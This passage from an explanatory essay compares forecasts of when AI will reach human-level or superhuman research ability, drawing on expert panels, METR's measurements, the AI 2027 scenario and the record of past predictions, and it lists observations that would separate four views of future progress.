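The panel's dates are conditional on the milestone arriving before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80 percent chance. The median date of 2050 therefore means a chance of roughly 40 percent by 2050, rather than 50 percent. The experts put a quarter of the conditional probability before 2039, which is about 20 percent overall.

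Lambert agrees with much of the case for fast progress. He thinks models will be superhuman at the engineering behind large training runs within a few years, because software can easily measure results such as training speed or cost per answer. He expects this to make experiments easier, but not to make the models dramatically different in nature. He also thinks they may not become superhuman at economically valuable work outside mathematics and programming.

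AI Futures' forecast depends heavily on METR's study of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI now multiplies Anthropic's pace by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November. When they kept only the model runs that matched the new estimate, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Other methods gave later dates. The latest, mid-2028, came from a trend in how much employees say AI helps them.

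Filtering the runs makes the model fit the new estimate but doesn't explain why the model had been wrong. Lifland and colleagues say they reached no strong conclusion about the reason. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz, who takes the risk of very fast progress seriously, puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He warns against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

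### How earlier forecasts did

In late 2024, Bloomberg and The Information reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were disappointed with their latest large training runs. OpenAI's Orion improved on earlier models by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Anthropic had announced Claude 3.5 Opus for that year and then removed the date from its website.

The research firm SemiAnalysis replied that Claude 3.5 Opus had performed well, and that Anthropic was using it to generate training data for a smaller model that was cheaper to run. Understanding AI thought both accounts could be true. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for its previous Opus model and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it had good reason to prefer the smaller one. But if the larger model had been much better, customers would probably have paid more for it.

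OpenAI's loss series partly supports the reports, but only for OpenAI's own pretraining. It would still have been wrong to conclude that AI was about to stall, because reasoning training brought further progress and pretraining later recovered, in 2026.

Forecasts of very fast progress have also missed. In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues describe AI taking over AI research during 2027. That was their single most likely year, but their median estimates were later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as predicted. They raised this estimate to about 75 percent in July. At 65 percent of the predicted pace, AI would take over research between late 2027 and mid-2029. Yet METR estimates that AI's contribution to research is now five months ahead of the scenario.

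Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, erred in both directions. He had seen reasonably good arguments that models might reach an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025, but he reported in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress had been only about 50 percent faster than the historical rate. By METR's central estimates, no model passed eight hours until February 2026. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, well below what METR's study implies.

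Many forecasters have revised their predictions in the same direction at about the same time. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, a post on LessWrong, shows that they moved their expected dates for human-level AI earlier during 2023 and 2024, mostly later during 2025, and earlier again during the first months of 2026. If forecasters respond this strongly to the latest models, their newest forecasts deserve some skepticism too.

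Over longer periods, forecasters have more often underestimated the pace of progress, as Naam admits even though he doubts an intelligence explosion. In 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, a group of 33 superforecasters gave a 25 percent chance of human-level AI by 2048, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. The 2026 superforecasters' answers imply about 40 percent by 2047, though the definitions differ. Another of the 2026 panel's forecasts already looks too slow. Its median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent success by 2030, and its superforecasters expected this by 2028. By Naam's account, Claude Mythos Preview had reached four hours at that success rate in early 2026, one doubling short of eight.

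### Observations that would separate the four views

All four views are compatible with fast progress over the next few months. They make different predictions for less common situations, such as a slowdown in the growth of compute:

| Observation | View it would favor |
|---|---|
| Compute grows more slowly, but capability keeps rising at the old rate without AI doing much more of the research | Trends continue |
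| Capability growth slows along with compute | Progress depends on scale |
| Mathematics and programming improve while tasks without automatic checks hardly do | A new idea is needed |
| Efficiency at constant compute rises faster each year without matching growth in staff or spending | AI finds the next advances |

The third pattern already has some support, because models did poorly on tasks that require judgment in METR's newest tests. Naam's figures for real work inside companies are another way to check it. If the gap between tests and everyday research closes, extrapolating from benchmarks becomes more reliable.

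Anthropic's next models will help test nostalgebraist's explanation. If the company simply adopted large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI, its progress should settle at the new rate. If AI is driving the acceleration, Anthropic's progress should keep speeding up, and so should progress at other companies that use AI heavily in research. Spending complicates this test because, as Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* notes, some skeptics attribute Anthropic's gains to investment in computing power that is growing even faster than the models' capabilities.

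Better data would help more than better arguments. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says experts disagree mainly because existing estimates of the returns to research rely on flawed data and models. Davidson wants AI companies to publish the measurements behind his calculation. To get them, a company would have to train a model with its newest methods on the previous year's compute budget, which in his example is a third of the compute used for its latest model.
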